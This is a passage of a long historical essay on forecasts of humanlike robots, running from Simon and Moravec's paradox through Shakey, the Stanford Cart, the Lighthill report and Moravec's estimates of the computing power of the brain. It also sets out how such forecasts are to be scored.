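# Forecasts of humanlike robots, from Moravec and the first robot laboratories to the DARPA challenges

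## What the forecasts claimed and how to judge them

Forecasts of humanlike robots are predictions of when machines will see, walk, drive and do manual work as people do. Researchers began making them in the 1950s, soon after the first electronic computers, and companies and governments later added their own. Many of the early forecasts were far too hopeful. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Hans Moravec recalled that experts in the 1950s had expected robots to clean floors and mow lawns within a decade or two, and he judged that robotics had "failed rather completely" to meet those expectations. Moravec built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and the same article contains confident forecasts of his own.

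By 1999 industrial robots had transformed car manufacturing, so whether "robots" arrived on time depends a lot on which kind of machine the word refers to.

### Factory arms and autonomous robots

The typical industrial robot is a jointed arm on a fixed base. Engineers program a series of positions, and the arm runs through them thousands of times a day. It needs little or no sensing because people have arranged for each part to arrive in the same place, at the same angle, at the right moment. An autonomous robot has to work without such arrangements, sensing its surroundings and choosing its own movements with no person steering it.

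Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations that one can either build a machine that adapts to a complicated environment or simplify the environment until a simple machine can work in it. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, illustrates this choice with the crossing of the American continent. The first explorers walked and climbed. The railway companies laid track for trains, which were very fast but useless off the track. Langlois thinks changing the environment is almost always cheaper, which largely explains why robots succeeded in factories first.

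Some machines fall in between. Most of the mobile robots on sale in 1999 were carts that followed signal wires under a factory floor. According to Moravec, laying the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the route was then fixed. Newer carts steered by bar codes and familiar walls, but a specialist had to tune the software for each stretch of the route, and a blocked corridor could still stop them. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs. Moravec thought a commercial robot had to run for six months without serious trouble. He counted only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide.

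Take away the wires and the robot has to solve problems of sensing, planning and movement that the factory had solved for it.

Sensing means working out from noisy measurements where the robot is, what is in its way and which shape in view is the cup. Moravec's laboratory divided the surroundings into a grid of cells. Each sonar or camera reading added a little evidence about whether a given cell was empty or occupied, and many readings together produced a usable map. Grasping requires a better map than steering does. Moravec (1991) wrote in *The Universal Robot* that to find one object in clutter, a robot would need a second, more precise sensor that measures distance directly.

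Planning means choosing a route, an order of actions and a path for the arm, and adjusting when a step goes wrong. Moravec imagined a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef. With a simple program, it would bang its elbow every time until the owner moved the robot or the manufacturer sent a fix, whereas a better program would have it try the other hand. Planning also uses facts the robot isn't sensing at that moment, such as what a kitchen counter is likely to hold or how hard to turn a tap.

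Movement depends on motors, hands, balance and energy. In 1991 mobile robots for human-sized spaces weighed hundreds of pounds, about a third of it lead-acid batteries. Legs used too much power, so Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots to roll on wheels that could lift themselves over steps. Hands were further along. A three-fingered hand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could hold and turn bolts and eggs. By 1999 Moravec considered the mechanical body attainable and the computer "brain" the missing part.

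In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot, in whole or in part, and does much of the sensing and planning for it. A film of a robot pouring coffee therefore proves little about its autonomy unless the viewer knows whether someone was controlling it. A humanoid robot has roughly human form, usually with two arms and two legs, and may or may not be autonomous. A service robot is any robot that works outside factory production, for example in a home, hospital or warehouse, and most look nothing like a person.

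### Moravec's paradox

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic, solve calculus problems and play good checkers, so the early optimists thought it natural that seeing and handling things would follow. In the early 1970s groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers. According to Moravec, even the best of these systems needed hours to locate a few blocks on a table and lift them, and many attempts failed outright.

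Moravec gave the general observation, now called Moravec's paradox, its best-known wording in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from a computer at checkers or on intelligence tests, and "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a plainer example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can effortlessly draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

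Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people do it badly. They don't notice how badly because until recently nothing could beat them at chess, and they aren't impressed by seeing and walking because everybody does both well. Moravec had already argued from evolution in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980). He pointed out that nearly all the intelligent creatures in nature are large animals that move about, and concluded that roving vehicles were on the direct path to human equivalence.

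In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out to be hard. These objections seem right if the paradox is meant as a general law. People chose the famous examples after the fact, and they rarely mention tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. But the paradox still holds as a narrower historical claim. In 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while robotics could provide only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

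The difficulty remains. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still lists grasping an object among the things that are easy for people but very hard for computers. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test for programs that control robot arms, bases its tasks on abilities that emerge early in childhood, such as reasoning about an object under a cover or in a closed drawer.

### What people quote as predictions

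Histories of robotics tend to quote very different kinds of statements side by side. The simplest kind is the dated forecast, which gives an event and a year. For example, Moravec expected mobile robots to do simple chores by 2010.

A conditional forecast applies only if some condition is met. For example, someone might say that a household robot is ten years away if governments fund it as the United States funded the Apollo Moon landings. If ten years pass without that funding, the forecast has not been proved wrong. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, made a remark of this type in 1977. He said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, traced the remark and also found a 1978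 article in which McCarthy gave the same range for domestic robots. McCarthy was probably half joking, but the forecast cannot be scored anyway, because a range that wide cannot be proved wrong within the lifetime of anyone who heard it.

Governments and companies also set targets, which may be meant to attract effort as much as to predict. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored funding it had cut. These responses did not depend on whether the computers appeared on schedule. The same caution applies to the later Japanese and South Korean targets for robots in every home. A missed date is still an error if one reads the target as a prediction, but the people who set it may have got much of what they wanted.

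Market projections estimate future sales, in money or units. Sales can match a projection even if the machine does far less than people once imagined, or miss it even if the machine works. Readers can also easily mistake a count of possible customers for a projection. When Moravec listed 10,000 guided carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and possibly a million forklift trucks as candidates for his planned navigation system, he was describing how many vehicles could use it and did not say how many owners would buy it.

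### A rule for scoring

Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing exactly what it claimed, its date, its conditions, how reliable the quotation is, what happened, and the direction of any error. Most disputes are about what was claimed, what happened, and whether the quotation is reliable.

A forecast should be judged by the outcome it claimed. A convincing demonstration is enough to fulfill a forecast that machines "will be able" to do something, but a forecast of robots in every home comes true only if people buy them. Widespread use can come decades after a demonstration. In 1995 an experimental vehicle, Navlab V, crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95 percent of the time, which was impressive but far from a driverless taxi service. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing about today's driverless taxis, considers large-scale service "orders of magnitude harder" to achieve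 than a first working version with a few dozen happy customers.

Some famous quotations are doubtful. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, able to "grease a car" among other things. Minsky denied having said it. His denial alone is weak evidence, since by then he had reason to be embarrassed, but Muehlhauser collects other reasons to doubt the quotation. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong. A quotation this doubtful should not count against a forecaster's record.

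A timing error is optimistic if the event happened later than forecast, or if the date has passed and it still hasn't happened. It is pessimistic if the event happened earlier. An error of form occurs when a different kind of machine ends up doing the job, as when a forecaster expects a humanoid with a broom but a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleans the floor.

No rule of this kind corrects for who made forecasts. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no view on how fast the field would move, and sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. The surviving forecasts therefore probably make the field look more hopeful than it was.

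### Simon's twenty years

Simon made one of the most quoted early forecasts in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), where he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, when Harper & Row republished the book as *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but the original date makes the deadline 1980.

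They also tend to leave out what Simon wrote next. His subject was the work that people would still have. His sentence about machines begins with "Technologically", and the next begins with "Economically". In that second sentence he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need "flexible manipulation" of the rougher parts of the environment. He named some manual work, the operation of earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

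The two sentences are compatible because comparative advantage would leave people with jobs even if machines could do everything. Simon gives an example in a companion essay, which Langlois quotes at length. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm will then use its computers for the accounts, and stenographers will make up a larger share of its employees, even though computers are faster at dictation too.

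The essay also shows that Simon saw part of Moravec's paradox 28 years before *Mind Children*. He thought computers would probably duplicate the brain's problem solving within a decade, but that engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". He was right about which would be harder, but he badly underestimated how long the work would take when he predicted that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than twenty-five years.

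| | Machines can do any work | People keep flexible work in rough surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1980 | 1980 |
| Conditions | None | Employers divide work by comparative advantage |
| Quotation | Reliable: Muehlhauser gives it in context | Reliable: same passage |
| Outcome | Did not happen | Happened |
| Direction of error | Optimistic | None |

The claim about machines fails on manual work alone, regardless of computers' progress in reasoning. In 2002 Langlois judged that engineers were still far from duplicating human perception and movement. More recently, Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work* reported that over a hundred companies were making humanlike robots and that it was "very unclear" when these robots would be able to do human work. The forecast is now more than 45 years overdue. Simon judged his own record more generously. In a 1994 interview he said that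 all his predictions had come true except one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four.

The claim about people has done much better, and Langlois finds that the predictions in the companion essay "hold up remarkably well". However, the claim was fairly easy to satisfy because Simon gave no figures for how many people would do each kind of work. He was also right partly for the wrong reason. He expected people to keep the rough work because machines, though able to do it, would be more valuable doing other work, but in 1980 people kept much of it because no machine could do it.

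### Machines and contests

Brooks gives the dates for the humanoids from Honda's to Atlas. DARPA is the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

- 1966–1972: Shakey
- 1973: WABOT-1
- 1979: Stanford Cart
- Late 1980s: Honda's first walking robots
- 1995: Navlab V
- 2000: ASIMO
- 2002: Roomba
- 2003: QRIO
- 2004 and 2005: DARPA Grand Challenges
- 2007: NAO; DARPA Urban Challenge
- 2013: Atlas
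- 2015: DARPA Robotics Challenge finals

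## Shakey, the Stanford Cart and the first robot laboratories

The trade magazine Electronics (1967) described three American laboratories that were building machines to see and act. Marvin Minsky's group at MIT was working on a camera-guided arm. Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson were building a vehicle to roam freely at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. John McCarthy was assembling hardware for an intelligent automaton at nearby Stanford University. Minsky called his arm a "visually controlled manipulator". Like the handful of others in the field, he generally avoided the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction.

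### What the builders expected

McCarthy seems to have had the highest hopes. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that when McCarthy started the AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec joined the laboratory only in the 1970s, so his account is second-hand, but it fits what McCarthy said in 2006 about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a field. He said the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than "we thought". From these two accounts, Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy started out about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. If McCarthy did expect a fully intelligent machine by 1973, he was badly wrong, but the evidence that he expected one consists of later recollections.

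In 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert started a "summer vision project" at MIT. He wanted programs that could name the objects in a picture, such as balls, cylinders and blocks, by matching them with a list of known objects. Nilsson (2009), in his history of AI, quotes the project's purpose, which was to use the summer workers effectively in building "a significant part of a visual system". Even that was much harder than Papert expected, but he did not predict that machines would see like people by September, despite the common claim that MIT planned to solve computer vision in one summer.

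Nilsson (1964), writing for SRI in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, asked the Defense Department to pay for machines that could do work normally requiring a person's continuous control. He thought existing techniques could already handle some of this work, including rough translation of scientific Russian and championship-style checkers. He left literary translation, poetry and executive decisions to later generations of machines. The programme would aim at tasks of middling difficulty: obeying spoken commands from a small vocabulary, controlling a city's traffic, learning championship chess, and running unmanned vehicles that could explore the Moon or patrol hostile ground. He was wrong to treat chess and cross-country driving as similarly difficult. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, no vehicle could reliably cross open country without a driver.

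Nilsson was much more careful about dates. He asked for three years for a first phase ending in a laboratory demonstration, and wrote that it was "impossible to estimate" how long a working prototype would take after that. SRI roughly kept to the three years, starting work on Shakey in 1966 and running the first complete system in 1969. Nilsson had also emphasised behaviour that the machine would learn for itself, but the builders programmed most of Shakey's skills by hand.

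A later proposal, *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance* (1965), did name a decade. In it, Rosen, Nilsson and Milton Adams gave their long-range goal as automata that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment, and wrote that the "time period involved is 1970-1980". This looks more like a planning horizon than a forecast, and its readers were military officials deciding whether to fund the work. As a forecast, it would have been too optimistic, since in 1979 one of the most advanced camera-guided vehicles still needed hours to cross a room.

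### How Shakey worked

Shakey was a box on two driven wheels. Its head held a television camera and an optical range-finder, and touch sensors like cat's whiskers stopped the motors when the vehicle bumped into something. It had no arm, so it moved objects by pushing them. A computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio.

The builders had decided on most of this at the start. In their first report (1966), partly reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), they called the mechanics of limbs and delicate grasping irrelevant to the project. They also did not try to shrink the computer, because they expected technology to provide small, powerful ones "sooner or later". They were right, but such computers arrived long after Shakey's retirement.

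The first version ran on a computer with about 200 kilobytes of memory, going by the figures in SRI's *Shakey*. *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) describes the easiest of its tasks, in which an experimenter typed in the robot's position and told it where to go. The robot turned towards the goal and took a picture and range readings. The computer worked out from these where the floor was clear, planned a route and sent commands to the motors. If the robot hit something the program had missed, it backed up, took another picture and planned again.

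A harder task was to push several objects together. The hardest was to push a box off a low platform, which the robot could reach only by first pushing a ramp up to the edge. The experimenters gave the program general rules about using ramps and left it to find the plan. Rosen wrote that the robot "quite often fails" because its wheels slipped, it pushed badly, or objects were not exactly where the program's model placed them. The program did not take new pictures along the way to check.

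SRI replaced nearly everything except the vehicle for the second version, which was ready in 1971. The new planner, STRIPS, worked on a list of logical statements about the rooms, such as where the robot was and which doors were clear. The programmers described each action by its preconditions and the statements it would make true or false. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to it, in one of the rooms it joined, with nothing blocking the door on either side. Afterwards the program replaced the statement that the robot was in the old room with one that it was in the new room. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for an action that would achieve it. If that action's preconditions did not yet hold, they became new goals, and the program continued until it had a chain of actions leading from the present situation to the original goal.

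Nilsson's 1984 report describes an example in which Shakey has to block a particular door with a particular box. STRIPS finds a five-step plan in which the robot goes to a door, enters a second room, goes to another door, enters a third room, and pushes the box into place. STRIPS also stores the plan in a general form, with blanks for the rooms and doors. The experimenters then put an unknown box in the way. A vision program measures the box and adds it to the robot's world model, and a supervising program fills in the blanks differently to send the robot through another room without any new planning.

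That example describes an experiment the group was planning and the results they expected, so it is not evidence that the robot ever did all this in one run. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that it could carry out block-pushing plans "on a very good day", over a period of hours.

Shakey also depended heavily on its surroundings, which Nilsson's report calls "real, but contrived". The objects were blocks and wedges with flat faces, painted red, grey or white. Black would have given the camera better contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light. The builders chose floor tiles with no detectable markings, ran a dark strip along the bottom of the walls, and used evenly spaced ceiling lights that removed nearly all shadows. In Simon's terms, they simplified the environment until their machine could work in it. Even so, they judged their first step towards general vision to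 be "very small indeed".

SRI's *Research on Intelligent Automata* (1970) gives the value of one Shakey contract, which ended in November 1969, as $492,677. Research on Shakey finished in 1972, and SRI retired the robot after a last public demonstration in the summer of 1973.

### Blocks and a water pump

MIT and Stanford also worked on stationary robots with an arm. Before the arm could pick anything up, a program had to find the objects in the camera's picture. Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program for this by 1963. In his history, Nilsson explains that the program looked for abrupt changes in brightness, joined them into a line drawing, and matched the drawing with stored models of solid objects.

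Some later programs worked from drawings instead of photographs. Adolfo Guzman's program SEE could pick out the individual blocks in a drawing of a heap, but at first Guzman gave it perfect drawings. When he moved on to photographs, he painted wooden blocks black and their edges white so that the edges would show up.

By the end of 1970 MIT had combined vision and arm control in a system that could look at a small structure of blocks, work out how they were stacked, and build a copy from spare blocks. The blocks were plain and flat-faced, and nothing moved except the arm. Hardly anything in a kitchen looks like that, so success with blocks was little evidence that a robot could do housework.

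Stanford's group started with blocks too, but in 1973 Robert Bolles and Richard Paul had its arm assemble a water pump from a base, a gasket, a top and six screws. Programmers did most of the planning in advance, writing a program for this particular pump. As the program ran, the computer used a camera and measurements of touch and force to correct small errors in position and to inspect the result. This was real assembly work, and the laboratory work closest to what factories wanted. Victor Scheinman, who designed the Stanford arm, later developed the design that became PUMA, a widely used industrial robot.

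### The Stanford Cart

Stanford engineers built the Cart in the early 1960s to study how a person on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon. It was a small remote-controlled platform with a television camera, and Moravec later wrote programs that let a computer drive it. His doctoral thesis describes how the camera slid along a 52-centimetre track before each move and took nine pictures. A program picked out small, distinctive patches in one picture and found them again in the others. Close objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the size of the shift gave the distance. The program then planned a path around the objects it had located, and the Cart rolled about a metre.

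The Stanford Cart took ten to fifteen minutes to travel each metre. In 1979 it completed several indoor courses of about 20 metres, taking around five hours each and swerving three or four times to avoid obstacles. It did worse outdoors, where it avoided two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved while it drove.

The Cart was in some ways a harder test of vision than Shakey because it worked without painted blocks, but Moravec simplified the task. The program never identified objects, and treated a chair as a cluster of points to go around. It needed a flat floor and stationary obstacles, and it could miss a smooth surface entirely if the surface had no distinctive patches.

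### *Life* and the "first electronic person"

*Life* magazine described Shakey very differently in November 1970. In Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which the Stanford Cart would have finished its 20 metres in about eleven seconds. It looks into one room after another, finds the platform in the fourth, and fetches a ramp.

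The same article contains Minsky's disputed promise of a machine with average human intelligence in "from three to eight years". Other researchers supposedly found his timetable "somewhat wishful", and many said "give us 15 years".

Minsky was still calling the remark "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the Shakey project, disputed Darrach's reporting as well as the quotations. Muehlhauser reports Raphael as saying that SRI was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything, though Darrach had written about Shakey hurrying from office to office as if he had seen it.

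Rosen's paper supports Raphael. In July 1970, four months before the article appeared, Rosen wrote that a new computer was "now being installed". Darrach wrote that during the platform task, Shakey noticed that only one corner of the ramp was touching the platform and nudged it until the gap closed. According to Rosen's description of the task, Shakey could not have done this, because the program did not check whether its intermediate steps had worked. Darrach may have invented the nudge or heard about a feature that SRI was hoping to add.

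He also writes that SRI's scientists said a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions and lay plank bridges over crevices. Rosen mentions a bridge over a crevice in his paper too, but as an example of an order that the "present state of the art" could not support. He thought people would, for the time being, have to break such jobs into simpler tasks and check each one.

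Some details in the article are credible. The ramp task was real, and SRI photographed it in October 1969. Shakey accepted orders in simple English, and the dark strip along SRI's walls makes Darrach's line about the robot watching the baseboards believable. But the 15-year forecast attributed to Minsky's unnamed colleagues is no better as evidence of their views than the three-to-eight-year forecast is of his.

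Minsky was still an optimist. In 1967 he had written, under his own name, that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". "A generation" is vague, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by 2000, so the forecast was too optimistic. He later said that he had been far more cautious around 1970 and had agreed with McCarthy on a range of four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that range before 1981.

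### Lighthill's criticism

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of using computers for advanced automation and for studying the brain, but objected to the research that claimed to connect the two, which he called "Building Robots". He thought this research had fallen far short of its promises. He was also unimpressed by new promises from researchers, who had written to him in 1972 about all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

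His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. A program that can choose among ten actions at each step has 100,000 possible plans of five steps, and 100 billion billion plans of twenty. Methods that worked with a few blocks in a tidy room would fail in a more complex setting. SRI had already encountered this problem. Rosen reported that one of Shakey's planning methods produced very large searches, and that even simple tasks still took an "inordinate amount of computation".

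Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh had built the best-known British robot, Freddy, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Michie replied to Lighthill in print, and later in 1973 he and McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television about whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Michie defended robots as a way to study how seeing, planning and handling fit together, and expected industry to need machines that people could quickly teach new assembly jobs.

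In his review of the report, McCarthy rejected Lighthill's categories. He thought AI was the study of problem solving itself, whether or not the results helped automation or explained the brain. He argued that researchers had always known about the combinatorial explosion, and that much of their work was an attempt to get around it. But he also admitted that a lot of AI research had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish the fact, without explaining the mechanism well enough for others to learn from it.

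Lighthill's scepticism about robots remained justified for decades, since nobody had a general-purpose robot in 1980 or in 2000. But he was wrong to expect that artificial intelligence as a field would break up over the next 25 years, with its parts going to automation and brain research.

According to histories that Muehlhauser quotes, the report led the British government to end AI support at all but two universities. The report cannot explain the decline of the American robot projects, because research on laboratory robots had already fallen sharply from about 1971, according to Raphael's 1976 book *The Thinking Computer*.

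### Estimates in the 1970s

When Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, their estimates of when human-level machines would arrive ranged from less than 20 years to more than 50. In 1978, McCarthy said domestic robots were "five to 500 years" away. He gave such a wide range because he thought AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", and nobody can predict when those will come. Moravec thought AI mainly lacked computing power, whose growth he could extrapolate.

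L. Stephen Coles of SRI, who had worked on the program that translated typed English for Shakey, said at a workshop in March 1975 that in 50 to 100 years an intelligent computer would be able to communicate with people and use "a respectable subset of natural language". His forecast can be scored because it gives a range of years. Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics* printed part of his talk. At the same workshop, Edward Fredkin of MIT said that engineers could build a useful household robot almost immediately.

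His range therefore began in 2025. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could already converse on almost any subject, so Coles was slightly pessimistic. Dating the achievement to Shakey, which accepted a small subset of English in 1969, would make his error much larger, but Coles knew that program well and must have meant something far more capable. He had also introduced his forecast as one about an "intelligent robot", but the first machines to fulfil it were chatbots, which have no body.

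## Moravec's estimate of the computing power a humanlike robot needs

Slow programs led Moravec to his best-known forecast. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s Stanford's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. He set out to estimate how much computing the brain does and when that much would be cheap, and he assumed that programs with human abilities would follow. His adviser McCarthy and, later, the economist Robin Hanson mostly disputed that assumption.

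### A million PDP-10s

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared a PDP-10 with human vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, and concluded that it applies about a thousand operations to each image. The eye handles about ten images a second, so he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations on million-pixel images every second.

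A PDP-10 running a carefully written program took at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times larger and would take 160 seconds. Multiplying 160 by 10,000 gives a gap of 1.6 million. Moravec then divided this by roughly ten, because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978, reached a similar figure by a different method. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10's figure on a comparable measure was 8.5 million. He called the difference "about a million", but dividing the first figure by the second gives nearly five million.

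In the same essay, Moravec forecast that in ten years a million dollars should buy computing power equivalent to a person's. A machine a little weaker than a PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, and he thought a million of them would match a person. The price of a transistor, counting gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years, and he expected microprocessors to speed this up to a thousandfold over the next ten years.

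This was much too optimistic. In the price table in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the best value for 1988 is a personal computer with 4.3 MIPS for $2,450. A million dollars' worth of them would have provided about 1,800 MIPS, whereas a million PDP-10s would have provided about 650,000 MIPS. In 2004 Moravec remembered his early forecast as ten years and a few billion dollars, given an effort on the scale of Apollo. That may be true of a first draft from 1974, but the 1978 essay doesn't make the forecast depend on such an effort.

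### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec started again for *Mind Children*, this time from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it fairly well, and robotics had programs that did similar work. Moravec gives the calculation in its later form in the 1998 paper:

- The retina sends signals from a million small patches of the image, each reporting an edge or a movement.
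- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a full image takes 100 million.
- The retina does this about ten times a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that get the same results as groups of a thousand or so neurons, without copying how the neurons do it.

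The factor of 100,000 is the weakest number in the estimate. In *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He used volume in the later version because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. By the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to 10¹².

In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg questioned whether the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The retina has to be flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing in the same space. He based his own rough estimate on the small columns into which neurons in the cortex are grouped, assuming 100 million columns, each connected to about one percent of the others, and 100 signals a second on each connection. At one instruction per signal,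 that comes to 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that volume is a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones from the same amount of material. He admitted that the retina might not be typical of the brain. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed the retina unusually well, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina has to be transparent, and the rest of the brain, which doesn't, may have evolved better designs, which would make his estimate too low.

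Later estimates mostly rely on other methods. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. These ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. He trusted estimates based on the retina less, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to copy everything a retina does.

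*AI Timelines on the Precipice*, a forum post, gives a much higher figure, based on the energy the brain uses and the minimum energy that physics allows for a logical operation. The figure is a guess at an upper bound, since the brain also turns energy into heat without computing anything.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching in neurons | about 10¹² |
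| Moravec, *Mind Children* | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Modelling the brain's mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| *AI Timelines on the Precipice* | Energy use, as an upper bound | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁰ |

Errors of this size have a limited effect on the forecast. If the price of computing halves every 18 months and the brain needs ten times more computing than Moravec thought, the forecast date is only five years later. Sandberg's figure would make it ten years later. Only something like the upper bound from energy use, which would add about 30 years, would make the forecast badly wrong.

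### When $1,000 buys a brain

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000.

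To estimate when computers would reach this level, he plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. Capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The last machine in his table, a 1997 Gateway personal computer, provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain, would take just under 20 more doublings. $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2017 if capacity doubled every year, in about 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2036 if it doubled every two years. He forecast that home computers would reach this level "before 2030", which left room for a slowdown.

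Engineers in the chip industry were then warning that progress might end within a decade. Moravec pointed out that they had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, and that solutions already existed in laboratories at the time.

Moravec was right about the price of computing power. He says he forecast in the 1980s that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations per second. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single graphics processor, Nvidia's V100, could perform about 10¹⁴ for roughly $10,000, ten times what Moravec expected for the money. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, describes the 1988 target as 10¹³ for $1,000 by the 2030s and calls it "remarkably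 accurate". The V100's ratio of speed to price roughly matches that target too.

The forecast of 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 is a harder test, and the result depends on what counts as an operation. An instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch a number from memory or compare it with another. A floating-point operation, the usual unit today, is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers written in a kind of scientific notation. Moravec took his MIPS figures from benchmarks that also exercised a computer's memory, whereas manufacturers usually quote the peak rate of arithmetic, which a chip reaches only if data always arrive in time. The rate also depends on precision, since the V100 reaches 10¹⁴ only when it multiplies tables of low-precision numbers and does about 1.5 × 10¹³ on ordinary 32-bit numbers.

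Moravec knew how misleading peak rates could be. In 1992 he tried to run his robot mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Graphics processors lose less time passing data on work like his retina calculation, where a program repeats the same simple step across a whole image.

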